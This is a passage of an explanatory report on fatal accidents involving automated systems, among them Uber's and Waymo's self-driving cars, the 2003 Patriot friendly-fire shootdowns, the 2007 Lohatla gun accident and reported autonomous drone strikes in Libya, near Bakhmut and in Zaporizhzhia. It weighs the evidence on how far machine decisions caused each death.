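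A good record on fault can also hide a serious weakness. Before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. This record gave little indication of how the software would respond to a person crossing the road in the dark.

To avoid arguments about fault, Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touched one of its cars, unless the car was parked in a valid parking space. It compares the total with a crash rate for human drivers that is also calculated regardless of fault. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. The reduction in injury crashes was 48 per cent for those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another and 96 per cent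 for those between vehicles at junctions. One would expect this difference if Waymos rarely hit other cars but cannot always avoid being hit by them.

Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, although they draw on crash reports that other researchers can check. They exclude motorways, and the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The road safety institute's own study found a smaller advantage for Waymo, with 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting those that a person would typically report to the police (Safe Home Alabama, 2026). Most of these would have been less serious than the crashes in Waymo's headline figure, so the two results can both be right.

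Deaths are too rare to settle the comparison yet. Suppose that Waymo's cars caused no deaths in their first 271.3 million miles. A standard rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened puts the highest rate compatible with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the distance:

3 ÷ 271.3 million miles ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles

The rate for all American traffic in recent years has been about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. This is only a rough guide because it includes motorways and all deaths, whoever caused them. Even so, at that rate, a record of no deaths over this distance would not by itself prove that the cars kill fewer people. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because there are more of them to compare.

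Counting deaths also misses dangerous decisions that have not yet hurt anyone. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix this. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The cars probably made wrong decisions in these incidents, whereas the Waymo involved in the San Francisco death did not.

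### Why a car can't work like a factory cell

In a factory, a sensor at the edge of a robot's cell stops the robot if anything breaks the beam, without needing to identify the object. A false alarm means some lost production, and a stopped robot is usually safe. Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, which would have been enough warning to stop a well-guarded robot.

An automated car's software has to predict which objects will get in the car's way and ignore the rest. The car passes parked vans, cyclists and people waiting to cross. If it stopped for all of them, it would hardly move, and a sudden stop can cause the car behind to run into it. Uber's one-second delay was meant to reduce false alarms, but it also slowed the car's response to a real emergency. Designers of factory cells face the same trade-off, though they can usually accept many more unnecessary stops.

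Lockout doesn't protect pedestrians either, because they cannot switch off an approaching car. They have also usually had no training in how the car behaves. Benavides could not have known that the car coming towards her was using Autopilot.

Companies can still limit where their cars go. In Tempe, Uber's automated driving software would engage only on mapped routes and was limited to 45 mph. These limits did not keep people off those routes. On a public road, people's safety depends mostly on what the car perceives and how it responds, unless an attentive supervisor has time to correct it.

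The road can also make a collision more or less likely. Where Herzberg crossed, the central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs prohibiting crossing. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on and added more signs. This made it harder to cross at one spot on an 11.2-mile test route.

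## Air-defence weapons that killed the wrong people: Patriot in 2003 and Lohatla in 2007

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the batteries' computers wrongly reported incoming missiles. The mistakes were comparable to the failure of Uber's software to recognise a pedestrian crossing the road fifteen years later. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. Some early reports suggested a computer fault, but investigators found a broken part.

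### How a Patriot battery selects a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. It defends an area against whatever approaches, unlike newer weapons that go out and search for targets. The radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and a computer uses this record, called a track, to calculate the object's speed, height and course.

The computer then has to identify the object. The battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should automatically return a coded reply. Armed forces call this exchange identification friend or foe, or IFF. An enemy missile won't reply, but a friendly aircraft won't either if its equipment has failed, so the computer also compares the track with stored criteria for each kind of threat. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, these include speed, range, altitude and angle of descent.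 The computer labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile, and ranks the threats.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Patriot's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes targets and a person must approve each launch, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any target that meets its criteria unless a person stops it, which is known as a human on the loop. Whether Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon in either mode depends on definitions that governments still dispute.

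Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the mode was a poor fit for Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and more room for confusion. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

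### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry into the shooting down of a Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait behind another aircraft. As it began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. These missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew believed they were the target. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

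The Patriot's stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. If, for example, one country's missiles dive at 700 metres per second and another's at 250, a rule that covers both could also cover a fast jet coming in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower.

The missing reply had two causes. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. Investigators thought its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications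 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working without the usual links to headquarters, not that the machine was making its own decisions.

The crew had about a minute to decide, though they may have had somewhat longer, since The Cove puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the ministry's words, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been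 a real missile.

The American investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

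On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker and homed in on an F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

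The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on US Central Command's findings. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile, as did the computers. In Hawley's account, they were reacting to an object that did not exist, and the interceptor hit White by chance. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing two missiles at the jet, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's claim that the officer did not intend to launch.

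False tracks were not unusual. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in the war, as saying that crews' screens showed incoming missiles where there were really American aircraft or nothing at all.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

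### Trust in a system that is rarely wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed at least eight. The board also examined the two shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.

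The board identified three main weaknesses. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this approach would be necessary in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to Iraq, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties there while Patriot engaged nine missiles.

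Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But it engaged only eleven targets in total, nine missiles and two aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were mistakes. When real missiles are so rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. This helps to explain why the crews' trust was misplaced. Even if the computer almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, an operator can be wrong to trust it when it reports one.

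Kahn and colleagues describe the crews' behaviour as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They note that in some incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified track. Hawley goes further, arguing that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, a team of Army researchers agreed and also called for reassessing how much expertise the job required. After 1991 the Army had instead cut training and used less experienced crews. But expertise does not solve the problem of attention. The general in charge of air-defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Uber's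 test operators faced a similar problem, and Hawley doubts that anybody can supervise such a system reliably.

More human control also takes time. After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That rule might have saved the Tornado, since headquarters had a fuller picture of the airspace. Waiting for approval would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, but no more missiles arrived. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley writes that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when operators met situations they had not trained for.

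The Patriot crews needed to be more sceptical of their computer, but a crew can also make a fatal mistake when its computer is right. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system with modes much like Patriot's, but the Navy's training favoured human judgement over automation. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

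### The gun at Lohatla

A twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers on 12 October 2007. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software fault, although an army spokesman had said he assumed the problem was mechanical.

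Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, told ITWeb that he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. He had not examined the gun at Lohatla, but his company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, and he said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control.

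The defence minister gave parliament a different account the following week, in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight guns stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way. In electric mode, the barrels could move within limits set by a computer. That day the crews were using manual mode, in which they aimed at a ground target and clamped the barrels in place.

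The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, it swung all the way to the left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in less than a second. Fifteen soldiers survived with injuries. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported a burst of an eighth of a second, and other reports gave eight shells in two seconds. The first day's news had described a far longer burst than any of these.

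In January 2008, a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turned the gun sideways and the lever that selected hand or motor operation. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that the soldiers' union had already asked the army to withdraw similar weapons until independent experts had checked them.

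*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence. The case against a software fault is fairly strong, because the gun was in manual mode and had a broken part, and other guns had the same kind of damage.

The finding on negligence is more doubtful, because the broken connection may explain how the gun came loose but not why nothing stopped it from turning towards the next crew. Young told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc, appeared to have been missing. He said they should be standard practice and would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, raised a similar question about fixed safety pins that limit the area of fire.

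The government did not help settle these questions. About a week before the minister announced the board's findings, Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) described opposition demands for the full report. Groenewald was still demanding it under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

### A broken part and a wrong classification

The Lohatla gun had a computerised mode, but according to the board's findings it killed in much the same way as a press with a broken clutch. End-stops could have protected the soldiers, much as a fence protects workers from a robot. No such barrier could have protected the Tornado's crew, because a Patriot missile has to be able to reach aircraft, so their safety depended on the battery identifying them correctly.

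Patriot's radar detected the Tornado and tracked its descent, but the computer misinterpreted the data, as Uber's car did. In White's case, according to Hawley, the error came earlier, when the radar reported an object that was not there. The gun at Lohatla could not detect the soldiers beside it.

It is harder to say whether Patriot's choice killed the Tornado's crew, because people decided to fire. The computer's label was still a cause of the deaths. The operators had almost nothing else to go on except the missing IFF reply, and they would have had no reason to fire if the label had been "aircraft". One could also argue that the deaths were due to human error, particularly as people had written the criteria and the rules of engagement. The computer had a larger role in White's death if Hawley is right, because it launched the interceptor without anyone deciding to fire at that moment.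 The gun at Lohatla made no choice.

Programmers had written Patriot's criteria into the computer, and nothing suggests that it had learned them from data. Investigators could therefore identify the rule that the Tornado had matched and recommend a narrower one. The Lohatla gun turned because a part broke, not because of a programmed rule.

The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the operators had waited a little longer to fire, and the officer in charge of the batteries might have aborted the interceptor that killed White. Hosken and colleagues reported that an officer at Lohatla risked her life trying to stop the gun, but by the minister's figures it finished firing in less than a second.

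## Drones that choose their own targets: Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had no pilot and that its software was supposed to choose what to hit. There are two earlier claims of this kind. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used autonomous drones against retreating fighters in 2020. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker said that ten autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The evidence is weakest for Libya and strongest for Zaporizhzhia.

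Unlike a Patriot crew, the people who launch these drones may have no contact with them when they attack.

### How a drone recognises a target

Until recently, most attack drones in Ukraine needed a pilot, who steered by live video over a radio link that the enemy could jam. *NYT*, Charter 97's summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes front-line units turning to drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

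A drone flying alone first has to find its way. Satellite navigation is easy to jam, so some drones compare their camera images with stored pictures of the ground along the route. Ukrainian intelligence found this method in a Russian model called the V2U in 2025, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

The drone then has to recognise a target, usually with a neural network, a program that learns what objects such as trucks look like from thousands of labelled pictures. For each frame of video, the network draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a score for how well the object fits that class. Ordinary code then discards any box that scores too low or whose class is not on a list of targets written by a person. If a box remains, the drone steers to keep it in the middle of the picture until it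 hits the object.

The cut-off score involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a car's automatic braking. Even small error rates add up because the network examines so many frames. At 30 frames per second, a network that wrongly reported a target in one frame out of 10,000 would do so about every five and a half minutes. Programmers can reduce such errors by requiring a detection in several frames in a row. But a small drone with a nearly flat battery has little time to recheck an uncertain detection, whereas a car can slow down while it does so.

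In a 2021 statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack (reproduced in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The weapon strikes whatever fits a description that the ICRC calls a "target profile".

A weapon's target profile doesn't have to be learned. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects transmitting. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street would not be carrying a powerful radar, but that image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier. The Harpy has as much freedom to choose its targets as many newer drones, but its designers could predict much more easily what would set it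 off.

### Lock-on and selection

News reports often describe a drone as autonomous because nobody was steering it when it hit, which is also true of drones whose targets a person chose. In the most common arrangement, called lock-on, a pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the software steers the drone towards it for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the American newspaper's reporting, notes that until now armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for this final stage.

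| Type of drone | Chooses the place | Chooses the object | Steers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | Person | Person | Person |
| Flying to set coordinates | Person | Person, before launch | Software |
| Lock-on | Person | Person, from live video | Software |
| Zaporizhzhia, as investigators describe it | Person | Software | Software |
| Near Bakhmut, as the maker describes it | Person, who sets an area | Software | Software |

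The last four could look identical to someone on the ground. To show that a drone selected its own target, an investigator needs evidence about its software or what its operators knew when they launched it.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord, with Turkish weapons and advisers, began an offensive against the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, wrote that drones then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. It listed the weapons as unmanned combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area before diving at a target. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with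 an operator.

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that explodes when it hits its target. KPBS (2021) reported that it can fly autonomously or under manual control. Its manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. After the UN report attracted attention, STM denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had a commercial reason to advertise the feature and a diplomatic reason to deny it, so neither statement is good evidence of what the drone can do.

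The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody, though its two sentences led to headlines about the first killer robots. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, made this point three months after the Panel's report came out. The Panel wrote "or" between the types of weapon, so readers cannot tell which weapon attacked whom. Even if the drones could attack without a link to their operators, the operators may have kept the link on.

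The Panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which probably means that Haftar's side lost many Pantsir S-1 air-defence launchers, since the preceding sentence is about how effectively the drones destroyed those systems. The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. Crews may have died in the launchers, but the Panel did not say so, and it credited the launchers' destruction to unmanned aircraft and autonomous weapons together.

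Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning had selected targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously, but said no outsider knew whether anyone had. He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to say what killed any particular person. McDonald's reading is closer to what the Panel wrote. The Panel was investigating an arms embargo, so it only needed to establish that the weapons were in Libya.

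The Libyan case therefore doesn't establish that anyone was killed, let alone by a drone that chose its own target. Kallenborn explained that better evidence would be hard to get because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in autonomous mode as it does under a pilot's control.

### Near Bakhmut, about 2024

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a much more specific claim. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, made it at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy.

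He described a single test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to an area their operators had set in advance, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". From then on, the operators had no video and could not control the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck" dead or destroyed.

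If this is accurate, Kokhanovskyy's drones went beyond lock-on and apparently chose targets without a person. Smith notes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the weapons he had examined a few months earlier could navigate through jamming and complete a strike, but only after a person had chosen the target.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so a story about how deadly they are could help him sell them. But it could also embarrass his government, because Ukraine prohibits AI from controlling the final stage of an attack on people. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test in about mid-2024, when Russia was advancing on Chasiv Yar, while SOFX places it during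 a Ukrainian counter-offensive.

The later flights could show that two soldiers were dead but not what had killed them, and this was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front. Film from before the test could have shown whether the bodies and the wrecked truck were already there. It is also unclear why ten drones set to attack everything apparently hit only about three targets. The others may have missed, struck the same targets, found nothing, or dived at objects not worth reporting. One academic who commented on the test thought it must have shown the Ukrainians that keeping people involved was more effective.

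Because the drones had no link to an operator, they also left little evidence. A piloted drone sends back video, which its unit can save. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. Missing records also make it harder to prove that an attack succeeded.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones' cameras detected the soldiers, the software selected them, and the drones killed them without anyone being able to intervene. This would be a much clearer case of a machine's choice killing someone than either Patriot shootdown. But the choice was crude, because a drone that attacks every person and vehicle it sees doesn't need to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a fighter from a man trying to surrender. The people who chose the area decided in advance that everyone in it was a target. Although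 the drones could fly to their victims, unlike mines, the test depended as a minefield does on those people being right about who would be there.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front. On the day of the attack, the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars. In prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, he gave the toll as two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. A third victim died later.

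The New York Times published a longer account on 24 August. As DroneXL summarises it, the drone was heading for the station but failed to get around an apartment building. It hit a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

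The two accounts differ on where the drone struck, which matters for determining what killed these people. Both may be correct if the wall was at the edge of the station and the blast reached the cars. The later account is probably more accurate, since it came after investigators had had seven weeks to examine the site and the wreckage.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia produces in large numbers. It normally has a pilot. Ukrainian drone experts, military officers and forensic investigators gave the newspaper four main reasons for thinking that this one did not:

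- It had a camera but no antenna through which a pilot could have controlled it.
- It was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which was sending radio signals.
- Wreckage from this attack and others contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is popular in robotics.
- The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They found pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code listing the kinds of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

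The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but they don't show that it chose its own target. Pilots control some drones through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, although investigators would probably have found the spool. A drone flying to set coordinates would also be radio-silent, as DroneXL acknowledges.

DroneXL argues that such a simple drone would have no use for a Jetson, but the V2U used one to navigate by matching its camera's view with stored terrain. Ukrainian investigators have also found a Jetson in a Russian cruise missile, and nobody could tell from the board alone what it did. The code is therefore by far the most important evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need to recognise a propane tank.

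The code shows what the drone could do, but not whether the software had picked out a tank before the drone hit the wall. Investigators would need a log of what the network detected in the last seconds of the flight to establish that, and neither Meduza nor DroneXL mentions one.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the country it accuses. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. Meduza points out that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The outside confirmation therefore covers only the hardware in other drones, not the code or the fatal drone.

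Some supporting evidence predates the attack. On 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. He was not a neutral observer either, but he reported this before the deaths, so he could not have made it up to explain them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is more cautious, writing that experts "believe" this.

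Russia therefore probably built this drone to select an object by itself, but it is unknown whether the drone had done so before it crashed.

### Who or what chose

People chose the petrol station as the target. Before launch, operators set the drone's course for it and loaded pictures of the route. They also decided to send an explosive drone into a city, to a place where drivers stop all day.

Software was meant to choose the target at the station. The investigators think it was looking for the propane tanks, which would explode if hit. Local air-defence officials said Russia's tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but the officials didn't know why. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in simulation to find particular objects. A network trained this way may perform worse on real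 streets, where smoke, shadows and parked lorries look different from the simulated ones. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are using the attacks to find and correct such mistakes.

The third step was the flight, in which the drone had to get past the apartment building. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes") reports that the drone hit the wall and its remains killed the three civilians.

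One way to judge each step is to ask whether the victims would have lived if it had been different. If the operators had not sent the drone to the station, all three would have survived the attack, so that decision was a cause of their deaths. It also created most of the danger.

The software's choice of object is much harder to connect to the deaths. The drone never reached a tank, and the published evidence does not show whether it had recognised one. If it had not, the feature that makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon played no part in the deaths. If it had recognised a tank and turned directly towards it, that choice may have put the drone on course for the wall of the building in between.

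The failure to clear the building determined where the explosion happened and therefore who died. No pilot made this mistake, and the software may not have made a wrong choice either. A drone can use stored pictures of the ground to find its position without having any data on how tall a building is. If nothing on board could detect the wall, the drone flew into it much as an old cruise missile might fly into a hill. If the camera did detect the building and the software misjudged the turn, the error was more like that of the Tesla that steered Walter Huang into a concrete barrier.

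Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because the drone crashed, but a successful flight might also have killed people. The drone could have set fire to a propane tank next to people filling their cars, and killed more people than the crash did.

### Whether a pilot could have done the same

A piloted Molniya could have killed the same three people. Small drones are hard to steer between buildings, though, and a pilot flying low can lose the video when a building blocks the signal. Pilots can also attack petrol stations deliberately. The acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, said that Russian drones had hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July and killed four people. It isn't known how many of those drones had pilots.

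Unlike this drone, a pilot could have noticed the people by the wall and turned away. The software had a list of objects to attack, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had a rule for calling off an attack when people were nearby. However, a pilot who had agreed to blow up a petrol station in the middle of a city might not have turned away for bystanders. A pilot could also have seen the building in time, if the video was still working.

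The larger difference is probably in how the city could defend itself. Jamming can make a piloted drone crash or miss by cutting off the pilot, but it has no effect on a drone that isn't receiving commands. If Zaporizhzhia's jammers would have stopped a piloted Molniya on its way in, the victims died partly because this one needed no pilot, even if its software never chose a target.

Other defences, such as nets, work equally well against piloted drones and drones that choose their own targets. A net is a physical barrier, like the fence around a factory robot, so it works regardless of how the drone picks its target. Tu.no illustrates its story with a photograph of a piloted Russian drone hanging in a net above a road in Druzhkivka.

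### The four questions in Zaporizhzhia

The drone sensed its surroundings with a camera and could compare the ground with stored images. There is no evidence that it detected the people by the wall, or that it would have treated them differently from the pavement if it had. In this respect it was more like the driverless forklift in Washington State than Uber's car, which detected Elaine Herzberg.

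The drone could probably choose which object at the station to hit and how to steer towards it. Only the steering has a proven connection with the deaths, although a drone following a set course with no ability to select targets could have hit the same wall.

The drone was trained to recognise propane tanks, but a person put them on its target list. Even the complete code would not have shown which water tanks or gas bottles the drone would mistake for its target.

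Nobody on the Russian side could have stopped the drone after launch, because it had no receiver. Its operators chose to give up this control because the enemy can jam a link used to cancel an attack. Ukrainian gunners could still have tried to shoot the drone down.

The Molniya flew unsupervised into a city to attack a petrol station. This was also well outside the limits that the ICRC had described five years earlier, in 2021, when it said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and away from civilians.

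### Later attacks and Ukraine's own tests

On 9 July, three days after the attack, another drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. That death was probably the fourth in Kharchenko's count. The strike may have been another test, since Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May, but there is no public evidence of how the drone chose its target.

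Ukraine is running similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister (not the Fedorov who governs Zaporizhzhia), said in July that its forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from them. These tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's prohibition unless the drones attack only equipment or the government has made an exception. Tom's Hardware reported in June that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax the rules. Governments met for treaty talks on autonomous weapons in November.

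Autonomous functions are also becoming common. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported at the end of October that dozens of Ukrainian units were using an "autonomous" drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. "Autonomous" could mean that the drone locks onto a target a person has chosen, that it selects the target itself, or something in between. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as next year.

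Future deaths may be harder to classify than those in Zaporizhzhia. In some tests of the V2U a person chose the target, and in others the software did. A new program can switch a drone between the two modes without any change to its hardware. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell which mode the drone had used only because whoever prepared it had not encrypted its computer.

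## How databases, regulators and treaty talks decide which deaths count

Several organisations keep records that could include the deaths described so far. Some record harm linked to AI, others record road crashes or workplace injuries, and one records accidents with robots. They differ on which machines they cover and how much a machine must have contributed to a death, and some leave out whole fields, such as war. Any count of deaths caused by AI therefore depends heavily on which organisation's rules it follows.

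### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm linked to AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated".

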